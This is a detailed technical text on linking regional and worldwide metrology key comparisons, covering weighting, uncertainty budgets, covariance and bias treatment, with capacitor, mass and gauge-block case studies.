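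Jeffery estimated the worldwide transfer uncertainty from the scatter of NIST's repeated measurements around a straight line fitted to each capacitor's drift. NIST's t_c is half as large as the others' because, as pilot, it had measured the capacitors several times. In Europe, NIST and PTB each measured the capacitor twice, which reduces t′_c by a factor of √2. NPL measured it between all the visits.

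### Weights and the result

Each laboratory's weight is inversely proportional to s_c²:

w_c = (1/s_c²) / Σ (1/s_c²)

For NIST, s_c² is 0.020² + 0.056² + 2 × 0.006² = 0.0036, so 1/s_c² is about 277. For NMi, s_c² is 0.040² + 0.080² + 2 × 0.400² = 0.328, so 1/s_c² is about 3. The sum over all six laboratories is about 615, so NIST receives 45 % of the weight and NMi 0.5 %. The published weight for NIST, 0.447, differs slightly from 277/615 because the printed inputs are rounded.

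NMi's position is weak because its value rested on a reference capacitor last measured against a calculable capacitor in 1988, and possible drift since then dominated its uncertainty. Its result changed by 0.2 parts per million between the two comparisons, well within the 0.57 that its s_c allows.

Among the other laboratories, repeatability was not proportional to accuracy. CSIRO-NML had an expanded uncertainty of 0.066 parts per million in CCEM-K4 but an r_c of only 0.010. NPL's figures were 0.094 and 0.084, so almost none of its uncertainty cancelled. NPL's expanded uncertainty was only about 40% larger than CSIRO-NML's, yet CSIRO-NML received twice the weight. For both CSIRO-NML and NIST, the largest term in s_c is t′_c. NPL's repeated readings of the European capacitor scattered in a way that Belliss could not attribute to the capacitor's journeys. Temperature was a possible cause, but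 the housing gave no direct temperature reading, so the results could not be corrected for it. A steadier European capacitor would therefore have improved the link more than better measurements by its two strongest laboratories.

The correction is the weighted mean of the differences, h = Σ w_c h_c. In the order of the table, the six contributions are

−0.0050 + 0.0052 − 0.0036 − 0.0010 + 0.0111 + 0.0007 = 0.0074

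which Delahaye and Witt report as 0.007 parts per million, with a standard uncertainty of 0.020. A plain average of the six differences would have been −0.018, because NMi's large difference would have counted as much as anyone else's.

Ten laboratories took part only in the European comparison. The Austrian institute BEV was 0.400 parts per million above the European reference value, so its linked result is 0.400 + 0.007 = 0.407 above the KCRV. The result of the Czech institute CMI moves from −0.250 to −0.243. Even CMI, the most precise of the ten, had an expanded uncertainty of 0.4 parts per million, about sixty times the correction, so the link did not change any laboratory's standing. The link did show that the two reference values agreed to within a few hundredths of a part per million, which could not have been assumed beforehand. An offset of a few hundredths would matter for a laboratory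 as precise as NIST.

Two laboratories that took part in the same regional comparison can be compared without h. Delahaye and Witt subtract BEV's European result from the BIPM's and obtain 0.022 − 0.400 = −0.378. Comparing BEV with the New Zealand laboratory MSL, which took part only in CCEM-K4, requires the correction and gives −0.026 − 0.407 = −0.433. The first method avoids the uncertainty of the link, but the published figures are then not all consistent. The difference between the BIPM's and BEV's deviations from the KCRV is −0.425, not −0.378, because the BIPM's results moved by 0.040 between the comparisons.

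### Checking that the linking laboratories agree

The result for BEV depends on which laboratory provides the link. BEV would be 0.198 parts per million above the KCRV if linked through NMi alone, and 0.508 parts per million above it if linked through NPL alone. A weighted mean is reasonable only if the laboratories' stated uncertainties can explain this difference.

The standard uncertainty of 0.020 comes from the stated uncertainties alone. A second estimate comes from how far the six differences actually scatter around h, and it is

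√[ Σ w_c (h_c − h)² / 5 ] = 0.0186

where 5 is the number of laboratories minus one. The quotient of the second estimate and the first is the Birge ratio. A value well above 1 would mean that the laboratories disagree by more than their uncertainties allow. Here it is 0.0186/0.0202, or 0.9.

The chi-squared test uses the square of the Birge ratio multiplied by 5, which is 4.24. If the stated uncertainties are right, this quantity averages 5 and exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time. The six laboratories pass the test, since 4.24 is well below 11.07. NPL contributes about 2.5 of the 4.24 because its difference of 0.108 is the furthest from h relative to its uncertainty.

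The test depends heavily on the values of r_c, as NMi's case shows. COOMET's derivation treats the changeable part of the uncertainty as the Type A part, the scatter of repeated readings. For NMi that was 0.03 parts per million, or 0.06 when expanded, but NMi declared an r_c of 0.400. Using the Type A value instead would have raised NMi's weight to about 0.10, changed h to −0.012 and brought chi-squared to about 14, above the limit. The drift of a reference capacitor is a Type B uncertainty that changes with time, so NMi was right to include it.

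The laboratories stated their values of r_c in spring 2001. The European report came out in February 1999 and the worldwide one in May 2000, so each laboratory could already see how far its own results had moved. This weakens the check on the stated uncertainties, although nothing suggests that anyone adjusted a figure to fit. CSIRO-NML submitted its value late only because of a discussion about what "reproducibility" meant.

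The French laboratory's withdrawal raises a similar difficulty. It was 0.216 parts per million below the KCRV and 0.110 above the European reference value, a difference of −0.326. If it had stayed in, with an r_c equal to its whole expanded uncertainty in CCEM-K4, 0.062, chi-squared would have been about 30 against a limit of 12.6 for seven laboratories, and h would have been −0.024. Delahaye and Witt do not say why it asked to withdraw, but it had grounds for doubt, because in CCEM-K4 it had measured the same capacitors by two routes and the two values differed by 0.5 parts per million. Leaving out a laboratory that distrusts its own results is sensible, but it is partly why the other six agree well.

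### How much the result depends on one laboratory

NIST has 45 % of the weight, so it could have a large influence on h. Removing one laboratory at a time and recalculating the weighted mean measures that influence.

| Laboratory removed | h (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.007 |
| BIPM | 0.014 |
| CSIRO-NML | 0.003 |
| NIST | 0.020 |
| NMi | 0.008 |
| NPL | −0.004 |
| PTB | 0.008 |

Without NIST, h rises from 0.007 to 0.020 and its standard uncertainty rises from 0.020 to 0.027. The change in h of 0.013 is smaller than either uncertainty, so the link still holds without its strongest laboratory. BEV's linked result would be 0.420 instead of 0.407, a negligible difference compared with its expanded uncertainty of 1.4.

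The chi-squared test might not have detected a real change at NIST. If NIST's difference had been −0.085 instead of −0.008, chi-squared would have been about 10.5, still under the limit, but h would have been −0.027. That shift of 0.077 parts per million is nearly four times NIST's standard uncertainty in CCEM-K4 and about thirteen times the r_c it declared. With six linking laboratories, the test can reveal gross inconsistencies, but a shift of this size in the most heavily weighted laboratory has to be found in that laboratory's own records.

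### Assumptions, and other ways to make the link

The calculation assumes that each laboratory's bias stayed reasonably constant between its two measurements, apart from the variation that r_c describes. Other methods do not need this assumption, but whether they are preferable is disputed. The weighted mean also treats the six differences as independent, which they are only approximately. All the CCEM-K4 results are differences from NIST's measurements of the capacitors, because that was the only way to remove the capacitors' drift. Any instability at NIST during those three years would therefore have affected the other laboratories' results too, at different points in the circulation.

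The CCEM accepted the procedure, but Delahaye and Witt expected that other methods would be needed in other circumstances, particularly where a committee wants to use a new comparison to improve degrees of equivalence it has already published.

In *General Linking Methodology with Application to CCT-K3 and EUROMET Project 280*, Steele, Wood and Douglas linked two comparisons of the triple point of mercury, a fixed temperature for calibrating thermometers, through four common laboratories. Instead of averaging the four laboratories' differences, they used each one to produce a complete table of differences between pairs of institutes. For each pair, they proposed keeping the entry that showed the closest equivalence. They argued that this uses all the data and rewards laboratories that have improved. But choosing the most favourable of several noisy estimates tends to make institutes look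 more alike than they are. Averaging avoids this problem, and the differences being averaged can be tested against one another.

More elaborate statistical methods are also available. *Linking CIPM and RMO Comparisons* (Bodnar and Possolo, 2025) tested three approaches on a comparison of mass standards: a simple heuristic, weighted least squares, and a Bayesian model that can allow for errors missing from the laboratories' stated uncertainties. The Bayesian model gave the smallest uncertainties and the deviations closest to zero, but this doesn't prove that it is more accurate, because the laboratories' true deviations are unknown.

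Although the 2002 procedure was presented cautiously, it became a model for later work. The Asia-Pacific comparison of 10-picofarad capacitors, measured between 2004 and 2006, used a similar calculation with the Australian, Chinese and Russian institutes as links. BIPM gives the correction as −0.004 parts per million, with a standard uncertainty of 0.017. CCEM has still not prescribed a formula. In its 2017 guidelines, it states only that it intends to provide guidance on linking, and it requires the report of each regional comparison to propose its own link. The report of the European capacitor comparison now under way will also have to propose one.

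## How the uncertainty of a link builds up

A linking correction is an estimate, so it adds a little uncertainty to every result it corrects. In the 10-picofarad comparison, the link added almost nothing to the uncertainty of the Czech institute CMI's result, because CMI's own measurement was much less precise than the link. For a laboratory eight times as precise as CMI, most of the uncertainty in the degree of equivalence would have come from the link and the travelling capacitor.

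### The terms of the budget

An institute that took part only in the regional comparison has the linked deviation

d = y + h − x_ref

and the uncertainty of that deviation is

u(d)² = u(y)² + u(h)² + u(x_ref)² − 2 cov(x_ref, h)

The covariance, cov(x_ref, h), is the correlation coefficient of x_ref and h multiplied by both their uncertainties. The signs follow the rule for the difference between two results in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM), the international reference for such calculations. The squared uncertainties always add. The covariance takes a minus sign because the formula for d adds h and subtracts x_ref, so an error that raises both by the same amount leaves d unchanged.

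Such shared errors arise because the linking laboratory usually helped to set the KCRV. If its worldwide result was too high by chance, h is too high by the same amount, and x_ref is too high by that amount times w, the laboratory's weight in the KCRV. An error that the laboratory repeats in the regional comparison cancels in h, so only S, the part of its uncertainty that changes between occasions, matters here:

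cov(x_ref, h) = w S²

Suppose a linking laboratory has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 mg in both comparisons, a correlation coefficient of 0.8 between its two results, and a weight of 0.16 in a KCRV whose own uncertainty is 0.2 mg. Then S² is 0.05, u(h)² is 0.10 and the covariance is 0.008. For a participant whose own uncertainty is also 0.5 mg,

u(d)² = 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.016 = 0.374

so u(d) is 0.61 mg. Without the covariance it would be 0.62 mg, so an analyst who leaves the term out overstates the uncertainty by only about 2 %.

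The formula also assumes that the participant's errors are independent of the link. BIPM notes that this is not true for some national institutes, which hold only secondary standards calibrated by a primary laboratory in another country. Such an institute shares errors with that laboratory and with every other institute that depends on it, and the analysis has to allow for this.

For bilateral comparisons in photometry, CCPR (2014) gives a more detailed budget, which separates the effects inside h and adds the travelling standards:

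u(d)² = u(y)² + u(x_ref)² + (1 − 2w) s_CIPM² + (u_r,CIPM² + u_st² + u_r,RMO²) + s_RMO²

s_CIPM and s_RMO are the transfer uncertainties of the worldwide comparison and the later one, and they allow for unnoticed changes in the lamps or detectors. The bracket, which represents the quality of the link, contains the linking laboratory's random uncertainty in each comparison and the allowance u_st for a change in its scale between the two, as do the weights that CCPR recommends for regional comparisons.

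The participant's uncertainty enters in full, systematic part included, while the linking laboratory's systematic part is absent because it cancels in h.

The factor (1 − 2w) accounts for the covariance between h and x_ref. If the travelling standard shifted before the linking laboratory measured it, the full error enters h and a fraction w of it enters x_ref. When w is 0.16, the factor reduces s_CIPM² to about two thirds of its value. The same reasoning applies to the linking laboratory's random error in the worldwide comparison, but CCPR does not reduce that term, which slightly overstates the uncertainty. When the weight is unknown, CCPR recommends setting w to zero as a conservative choice.

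### The cost of the 10-picofarad link

For each of the ten laboratories that took part only in the European comparison, Delahaye and Witt combine four terms in quadrature. The table shows these terms for CMI and for a hypothetical laboratory with an expanded uncertainty of 0.050. All figures are expanded uncertainties in parts per million, and the shares are fractions of the squared total.

| Term | Size | Share for CMI | Share for the hypothetical laboratory |
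|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own measurement | 0.400 or 0.050 | 94.6 % | 21 % |
| European travelling capacitor | 0.080 | 3.8 % | 55 % |
| Linking correction h | 0.040 | 0.9 % | 14 % |
| KCRV | 0.034 | 0.7 % | 10 % |
| Total | | 0.411 | 0.108 |

Delahaye and Witt publish 0.412 for CMI, which differs from the table's value only in the last digit. Linking raised CMI's uncertainty by 3 %, but it would more than double that of the hypothetical laboratory. Knowing h exactly would hardly reduce the hypothetical laboratory's total uncertainty, which would still be 0.100, because the European capacitor contributes the largest single term. The capacitor's instability counts twice in a linked result, because it affects both the participant's own measurement and the linking laboratories' measurements, from which the analysts calculate h.

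CSIRO-NML, the Australian institute, took part in both comparisons, so its figures show how much linking adds to the uncertainty of a real high-precision laboratory. Its degree of equivalence from the worldwide comparison has an expanded uncertainty of 0.069. In the European comparison its own uncertainty was 0.078, and the capacitor raised that to 0.112. If it had taken part only in Europe, the uncertainties of the correction and the KCRV would have raised the total to 0.124, nearly twice the worldwide figure.

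Delahaye and Witt leave out the covariance between h and the KCRV. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, CMI's total uncertainty would fall only from 0.411 to 0.408, and the hypothetical laboratory's from 0.108 to 0.095.

### Number and quality of linking laboratories

If several equally good linking laboratories have independent errors, the uncertainty of h falls with the square root of their number. Two laboratories reduce it by 29 % and four halve it. In practice their quality varies so much that one of them may matter more than all the others. Recalculating the 10-picofarad budget with different linking laboratories gives these expanded uncertainties:

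| Linking laboratories | U(h) | CMI | Hypothetical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 0.040 | 0.411 | 0.108 |
| five, without NIST | 0.054 | 0.413 | 0.114 |
| NIST alone | 0.060 | 0.414 | 0.117 |
| CSIRO-NML alone | 0.090 | 0.419 | 0.135 |
| NMi alone | 0.572 | 0.703 | 0.581 |

Linking through NIST alone would have given CMI almost as low an uncertainty as linking through all six laboratories. With NMi as the only link, CMI's uncertainty would have been 70 % higher, even though CMI's own measurements would have been the same.

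A poor link also makes the comparison a weaker test. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has an error of 0.3 parts per million, six times its claimed expanded uncertainty. With a link through all six laboratories, its En would be about 2.8, which would reveal the error, but with a link through NMi alone, its En would be about 0.5 and it would pass.

The extra linking laboratories mainly serve as a check, since U(h) for NIST alone depends entirely on NIST's own statement of its reproducibility. According to BIPM's 2004 guidelines, the time since the worldwide comparison should not exceed what the Consultative Committee recommends for the stability of the standards.

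Adding linking laboratories cannot remove all of the uncertainty. CCPR's budget for two linking laboratories and a pilot that is not one of them multiplies the squares of the pilot's random uncertainty and the regional transfer uncertainty by 1 + W₁² + W₂², where W₁ and W₂ are the laboratories' weights in the link. The 1 comes from the participant's own exchange with the pilot, and the rest from the linking laboratories' exchanges. The factor is 2 with one linking laboratory and 1.5 with two of equal weight, and it cannot fall below 1 however many are added.

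### Correlation between a linking laboratory's two results

Suppose a linking laboratory's two results each have a standard uncertainty of 1. If their errors are independent, h has an uncertainty of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. If the correlation coefficient is 0.5, the uncertainty is √(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. At 0.8 it is 0.63, and at 0.9 it is 0.45. The coefficient therefore has a large effect on the link's uncertainty, particularly near 1, and a laboratory can calculate the coefficient only if it knows which errors its two results share.

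Laboratories do not always supply data on how their results are correlated. BIPM's *Linking EUROMET.M.M-K1 and CCM.M−K1* (2007) describes a link between two comparisons of 1 kg stainless-steel weights. Ten laboratories took part in the European comparison, piloted by NPL, and 14 in the worldwide one, piloted by the BIPM. PTB, NPL and the Italian institute INRIM took part in both. The analysts had no correlation data, so metrologists from NPL and the BIPM agreed on a correlation of 0.8 between any two results from the same laboratory and 0.4 between results from different laboratories. They set the second value above zero because all the laboratories traced their mass standards to the BIPM and used the same air-density formula to correct for the buoyancy of the weights.

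The analysts then used generalised least squares, which finds the values that best fit all the data at once, given their uncertainties and correlations. The 23 results they used were ten laboratories' measurements of two travelling weights and the three linking laboratories' deviations from the KCRV. From these they estimated the ten laboratories' biases and the masses of the two weights, 12 unknowns in all.

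The seven laboratories that needed a link had deviations between −30 and +9 micrograms, with expanded uncertainties between 33 and 43. The Finnish institute MIKES came closest to disagreeing, with a deviation of −30 and an uncertainty of 34. Chi-squared was about 11, the value expected for 23 results and 12 unknowns. Any value up to 19.7 would have passed the test, so the result only weakly supports the two chosen coefficients.

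A simplified calculation shows roughly how much the choice of coefficients mattered. If each linking laboratory has a standard uncertainty of 14 micrograms, roughly the average of their stated values, the formula for u(d) reproduces all seven published uncertainties to within 1 microgram. Lowering the coefficient between a linking laboratory's results in the two comparisons from 0.8 to 0.4 then nearly doubles the uncertainty of h, from 4.4 to 8.5 micrograms. But the expanded uncertainty for MIKES rises only from 34 to 37 micrograms, because most of it comes from the laboratory's own measurement. The coefficient of 0.4 between different laboratories has almost no effect, since an error common to every laboratory in both comparisons cancels in h. Agreeing on coefficients by discussion was good enough for these participants, but would not have been for laboratories with uncertainties of 5 micrograms.

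### A link through one laboratory

A recent link for gauge blocks had only one linking laboratory. Gauge blocks are steel or carbide blocks of accurately known length that workshops use to set their instruments. National institutes measure them by comparing them with the wavelength of laser light. *Calibration of gauge blocks by Optical Interferometry* (Álvarez, Beer and colleagues, 2021) reports a bilateral comparison, SIM.L-K1:2007.1, between the Argentine institute INTI and the Mexican institute CENAM. INTI's previous comparison was ten years old and covered lengths only up to 100 mm, and INTI had since extended its declared capability to 300 mm.

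INTI supplied eleven steel blocks between 0.5 and 300 mm long. CENAM had them from August 2018 to May 2019, and INTI then measured them by the end of June. Both sent their results to the Canadian institute NRC, which acted as a neutral third party.

CENAM also took part in the worldwide comparison CCL-K1:2011. *Evaluation for linking the bilateral SIM.L-K1:2007.1* (Álvarez and Bastida, August 2026) used the results of that comparison to calculate h for each length. The figures below are in nanometres. The CENAM column gives the laboratory's standard uncertainty in the bilateral comparison.

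| Block (mm) | Worldwide block (mm) | h | u(h) | u for CENAM | INTI's d | U(d) | En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −54.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3 | 27 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 3 | −55 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 4 | 32 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 100 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 21 | 65 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16 | 67 | 0.23 |
| 150 | 152.4 | 457.0 | 29.3 | 28.6 | −21 | 96 | −0.22 |
| 300 (A) | 254 | 230.0 | 51.7 | 54.8 | 10 | 182 | 0.06 |
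| 300 (B) | 254 | 782.0 | 51.7 | 54.8 | 36 | 182 | 0.20 |

The corrections are large because each result is a block's deviation from its nominal length, and the two comparisons used different blocks. CENAM found one 300 mm block 540 nm too long and the other 12 nm too short, and the two values of h for that length differ by the same 552 nm. The block's own deviation cancels in d, which is INTI's difference from CENAM plus CENAM's deviation from the KCRV. At 100 mm, INTI was 5 nm below CENAM, and CENAM had been about 21 nm above the KCRV, so INTI is 16 nm above it.

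No laboratory had measured a 50 mm block in the worldwide comparison, so Álvarez and Bastida multiplied the 50 mm results by the ratio of CENAM's uncertainties at the two lengths, 20.3/12.9, and linked them at 100 mm. A block's deviation from nominal may not grow in proportion to the uncertainty, but the scaling had no effect on d here because both laboratories had reported 27 nm, and their difference was zero at any scale. The linked deviation of 21 nm is therefore CENAM's own deviation at 100 mm.

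Álvarez and Bastida excluded any block for which CENAM's En was above 1 in the worldwide comparison. Four of the eleven blocks (1.47, 6, 10 and 25 mm) are absent from the linked results, though they do not say which failed this test and which had no suitable counterpart. All seven linked results agree with the KCRV.

#### The sign of the covariance

The article's equation for the uncertainty of h has a plus sign before the covariance:

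u(h)² = u(x_c)² + u(y_c)² + 2 cov(x_c, y_c)

Since h is the difference x_c − y_c, the GUM requires a minus sign before the covariance term. The published values of u(h) indicate that Álvarez and Bastida did use a minus sign in their calculation. Errors that CENAM repeated in both comparisons, for example in its laser wavelength or its correction for the air, make the covariance positive. With a plus sign, u(h) would then have to be larger than CENAM's uncertainty in the bilateral comparison. At 300 mm it is smaller, 51.7 nm against 54.8 nm. At 0.5 and 100 mm the two are equal, which with a plus sign would mean that CENAM's worldwide results had no uncertainty. A minus sign and a correlation coefficient of 0.5 give this equality if CENAM's uncertainty was the same in both comparisons.

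INTI's results therefore appear to be sound, and the error seems to be only in print. But an analyst who copied the equation would get a u(h) of 35.2 nm instead of 20.3 nm at 100 mm. INTI's expanded uncertainty there would rise from 67 to about 88 nm, making a real disagreement easier to overlook. Álvarez and Bastida also say that accounting for correlation prevents an underestimate of the uncertainty, but a positive correlation between CENAM's two results reduces u(h), so ignoring it would have overestimated u(h). Their equation for u(d) correctly subtracts the covariance term between h and the KCRV, and they report that this term lowered the uncertainty by up to 12 nm.

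#### What a single link leaves untested

Álvarez and Bastida also calculated Birge ratios, 0.28 for the short blocks and 0.35 for the long ones, and took them to confirm the linking procedure. These ratios compare INTI's deviations with their uncertainties, so they cannot reveal a change at CENAM. If CENAM's measurements of a 100 mm block had shifted by 30 nm in the roughly seven years between the comparisons, INTI's deviation would have been 46 or −14 nm instead of 16 nm, and either value would have passed. The article relies on CENAM having used the same measurement system both times, and has no separate term for a change in CENAM's scale.

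The budget has no separate term for changes in the blocks either. The short blocks had been fairly steady since about 2008, but one of the 300 mm blocks shortened by about 49 nm between INTI's last measurement in 2018 and CENAM's. Because this happened before either laboratory measured the block for the comparison, their results, −12 and −11 nm, agree. If the block had shortened between those two measurements, the 49 nm would have appeared as a difference between the institutes.

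### When the objects limit the link

The Consultative Committee for Length (CCL) advises that strict numerical linking is usually not appropriate in its field. Its comparisons test techniques and competence rather than national standards, because the errors in measuring a block are several orders of magnitude larger than those in realizing the metre. The blocks also differ between comparisons, their stability is usually unpredictable, and some laboratories cannot fully correct for errors that depend on the block.

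The bilateral comparison illustrates such an error. Light does not reflect exactly at the mechanical surface of the steel, so laboratories apply a phase-change correction that depends on the material and roughness of the block and of the plate beneath it. Álvarez and colleagues give this correction as +2 nm for CENAM and −22 nm for INTI, mainly because the two institutes used different plates. If CENAM's correction was slightly wrong for the 2011 blocks, it may have been wrong by a different amount for INTI's blocks. The difference would not cancel in h, even if CENAM's staff worked consistently.

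A link like INTI's can still be right despite CCL's advice, since a large enough u(h) can cover such effects. But the advice makes the coefficient of about 0.5 more plausible than the 0.8 that the mass analysts used.

An Asia-Pacific comparison of gauge blocks shows how quickly a region can lose its linking laboratories. Kang, Hirai and colleagues (2026) report in *Gauge blocks by interferometry* that three of the region's institutes had taken part in the worldwide comparison of 2011. The Singaporean institute withdrew from the regional comparison when the pandemic delayed its relocation, and the Chinese institute NIM was an outlier on both long blocks, of 400 and 500 mm. Only the Japanese institute NMIJ can link the long blocks, while both NIM and NMIJ can link the 18 short ones.

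The long blocks were also shrinking, by 39 and 49 nm a year. KRISS, the Korean institute that piloted the comparison, estimated the shrinkage by fitting its own measurements. At the fitted rate, the 400 mm block lost about 72 nm between January 2020, when KRISS's turn to measure it began, and October 2021, when it returned from its tour. That is more than twice the standard uncertainty of the most precise laboratories' deviations. KRISS therefore defined the regional reference value as a straight line that falls with time, and compared each laboratory's result with the value on the date of its measurement. This removes a steady drift, but the slope is itself uncertain, and the line would not account for a sudden step like the one in INTI's block.

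Unlike the mass analysts, KRISS checked each possible correlation between laboratories individually. NMIJ had calibrated the Malaysian institute's reference blocks, so the two laboratories might share errors from the instruments NMIJ uses to measure the air. NMIJ confirmed that it had recalibrated those instruments in between. Three other institutes had sent reference blocks to NPL, which replied that it had measured them on three different machines. Kang and colleagues concluded that no significant correlation remained. Recalibration removes errors from the old calibration but not errors in the method itself, such as in the formula for the refractive index of air.

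### Data that certificates leave out

These inquiries were necessary because an ordinary calibration certificate gives a value and an expanded uncertainty but doesn't show which errors the laboratory will repeat. Hall and Koo (2021), in *Digital Representation of Measurement Uncertainty*, argue that digital certificates could carry this information. At the Measurement Standards Laboratory of New Zealand, they rebuilt a link between two comparisons of spectral transmittance, the fraction of light of a given wavelength that passes through a filter. They used a subset of data from real comparisons, changing some of it to remove small inconsistencies. The worldwide comparison had eleven participants and a pilot, and the regional one had seven participants and a pilot. The regional pilot and one other participant provided the link.

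Hall and Koo stored each result as an "uncertain number", a record of the value and every component of its uncertainty. Each component has a unique identifier, so software can detect the errors that two results share when it combines them. When Hall and Koo subtracted one participant's two measurements of the same filter, every systematic component cancelled, leaving only the random ones. The minus sign in the GUM's rule for differences has the same effect, but Hall and Koo did not have to choose a correlation coefficient.

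The method follows *Linking an RMO or bilateral comparison to a primary CCPR comparison* (Koo and Hall, 2020), which sets out the mathematics of the link and its several sources of correlation. In the worldwide comparison, each degree of equivalence had 278 uncertainty components. The number rose to 302 after the link because a linked result depends on the measurements of every participant that contributed to the key comparison reference value (KCRV), as well as on the regional measurements.

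Most of the 302 components are tiny, but the larger ones differ from one laboratory to the next. For the participant with the largest uncertainty, the main components all came from its own measurement, while for the one with the smallest, they came from the pilot's measurements of its filter and from the other linking laboratory. Hall and Koo conclude that the pilot or the linking laboratories may limit how well a comparison can support a participant's declared capability. The same limit could apply to the hypothetical 10-picofarad laboratory. The case study also had fewer than the required two effective linking laboratories, because one had 93 % of the weight in the link.

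Hall and Koo acknowledge that a link needs only the systematic and random totals for each laboratory, not all 302 components, so analysts can manage without their format. But ordinary certificates do not give these totals, so participants have to submit them separately. The organizers of a worldwide comparison also have to anticipate what later regional links will need. The leading proposals for digital certificates in 2021 would not have solved this problem, because they would have included only intervals or expanded uncertainties.

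Missing data can increase the uncertainty of a link. Under CCPR's rules for older comparisons, the linking laboratory's full declared uncertainty in the worldwide comparison replaces u_r,CIPM and u_st in the budget if nobody recorded the split between random and systematic effects and the stability of the laboratory's scale is unknown. In the earlier example of CCPR's weights, laboratory A, whose uncertainty was mostly systematic, had 92 % of the weight, and the uncertainty of the link through it was 0.09 %. Laboratory B, whose uncertainty was mostly random, had the rest of the weight. Without the split, the same measurements give an uncertainty of 0.31 % for the link through A, compared with 0.29 % for B, and A's weight falls to 46 %.

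CCPR lets the analyst set u_st to zero if the interval between the comparisons was short or the laboratory has other evidence that its scale was stable. A digital record would preserve the split between random and systematic effects, but it would not show whether the scale was stable. Hall and Koo also took the allowance for a shift in each linking laboratory's scale from that laboratory's own report.

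## Whether to correct for a linking laboratory's own bias

INTI's linked result for a 50 mm gauge block is 21 nm above the KCRV, and all of that difference comes from CENAM's deviation in the worldwide comparison. The deviation was within CENAM's uncertainty, so it may have been chance. If CENAM always measures about 21 nm long, then so does INTI, and INTI's linked result should include the deviation. If the deviation was chance, the link adds CENAM's error to INTI's result.

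Such an error would shift every linked result in a regional comparison in the same way. Statisticians disagree about how much of a linking laboratory's deviation should be included in h.

### Lasting bias or chance

One school treats a laboratory's deviation from the key comparison reference value (KCRV) as an estimate of its hidden bias. In White's 2004 model, each laboratory's result is the true value plus the laboratory's bias and a random error. This gives one more unknown than there are results, so White requires the biases, each divided by the square of its laboratory's uncertainty, to sum to zero. The estimated bias is then the laboratory's result minus the reference value, x − x_ref.

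Cox and Shirono (2023), in *Analysis of a regional metrology organization key comparison*, treat the deviation as a test statistic instead. They assume that a laboratory has no errors beyond those its stated uncertainty covers, and use En to test that assumption with a 5 % risk of a false alarm. If the laboratory passes, there is no evidence of a bias and so nothing to correct. They argue that if deviations were physical biases, institutes should correct for them whatever their En values, and that in many fields institutes seldom do.

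In a single worldwide comparison, both schools calculate the same deviations and uncertainties. They differ in a regional comparison, because the link depends on how the linking laboratory performed on a second occasion.

Official guidance allows both views. CCPR describes a participant's degree of equivalence as the best estimate of its systematic offset. BIPM's guidance on comparisons of light measurements allows either a plain difference from the KCRV or an estimated laboratory effect, which represents systematic errors the laboratory may have overlooked. In timekeeping the deviation is plainly physical. The Hungarian clock was thousands of nanoseconds slow, and its users could correct for that.

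The 10-picofarad comparisons provide a little evidence on whether a laboratory's bias persists, because seven laboratories took part in both the worldwide and the European comparison. Three of them were more than 0.1 parts per million from the KCRV in the worldwide one. From that comparison to the European one, the deviation of the Dutch laboratory NMi shrank from −0.772 to −0.570 and NPL's from 0.198 to 0.090, while the French laboratory's changed sign, from −0.216 to +0.110. NMi's deviation probably lasted because its reference capacitor had drifted. Three laboratories are too few for a general rule, but neither full persistence nor pure chance describes these results well.

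### Methods that carry over the whole deviation

The difference between a linking laboratory's two results has two parts:

x − y = (x_ref − y) + (x − x_ref)

The first bracket is the correction that would apply if the laboratory agreed exactly with the KCRV. The second is the laboratory's deviation, which this method carries over in full. Kharitonov and Chunovkina (2006) and Decker, Steele and Douglas (2008) average these differences over the linking laboratories, giving more weight to differences with smaller uncertainties. Delahaye and Witt did much the same in 2002, and Álvarez and Bastida followed Decker's version for the gauge blocks.

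Sutton's 2004 least-squares method assigns each laboratory a single bias for both comparisons and finds the biases that best fit all the results together. Elster, Chunovkina and Wöger (2010) start from the linking laboratories' published deviations and account for the correlation between them, which arises because every deviation contains the same x_ref. According to Cox and Shirono, the two procedures give identical results when the KCRV is a weighted mean. BIPM's 2004 guidelines describe a least-squares method as a more complete way to link because it can handle several travelling standards, repeated measurements and correlations.

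The link between the two comparisons of 1 kg weights used Sutton's approach, and the fit also produced new deviations for the linking laboratories. The deviation of the Italian institute INRIM was 0 micrograms in the worldwide comparison and +12 in the fit, with an expanded uncertainty of 26. Under BIPM's rules, a linking laboratory keeps its original figure, so the new one has no official effect. The link did not depend on the treatment of bias, because the worldwide deviations of PTB, INRIM and NPL were close to zero (−1, 0 and 2 micrograms, against standard uncertainties of 13 to 16).

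### A method that carries over part of it

Cox and Shirono assume that a linking laboratory's results x and y are normally distributed around the values of the two transfer standards, with spreads given by the stated uncertainties u(x) and u(y). The errors in x and y have correlation coefficient r. The model has no separate term for the laboratory's bias. The quantity to be estimated is the difference between the values of the two transfer standards, and h is its estimate.

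They choose the h that makes x − x_ref and y + h − x_ref jointly as small as possible, given their uncertainties and correlation. With one linking laboratory, the solution simplifies to

h = (x_ref − y) + β (x − x_ref), where β = r u(y) / u(x)

The factor β is the share of the deviation that the link carries over, and it follows from what a known error in x implies about the error in y. If the errors have nothing in common, r and β are both 0, and the worldwide result can't be used to estimate the laboratory's error in the regional comparison. Both are 1 when the errors are identical, and the formula reduces to x − y.

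With several linking laboratories, each provides its own value of h from this formula, and the final h is their weighted mean. The weight of each is proportional to

1 / [(1 − r²) u(y)²]

The denominator is the part of the laboratory's regional uncertainty that cannot be predicted from its worldwide result. A laboratory that tends to make the same errors in both comparisons therefore gets more weight, as it does in the other methods.

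CENAM's published uncertainties for the gauge blocks are consistent with an r of about 0.5 and equal uncertainties in the two comparisons, so β would also be 0.5. The link would then carry over about 10 nm of CENAM's 21 nm deviation. INTI's deviation would fall from 21 to about 10 nm for the 50 mm block and from 16 to about 6 nm for the 100 mm block. The expanded uncertainties were 65 and 67 nm, so INTI passes either way.

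Cox and Shirono also hold the KCRV fixed, because under the CIPM MRA a regional comparison must not alter it. Its uncertainty still enters the uncertainty of every linked result. If the fit could adjust the KCRV, the linking laboratories' regional measurements would change it slightly, and Cox and Shirono concede that the new value might be better because it would rest on more data. *A Bayesian approach to the linking of key comparisons* (2015) drops the CIPM MRA restriction and gives no comparison priority over the others.

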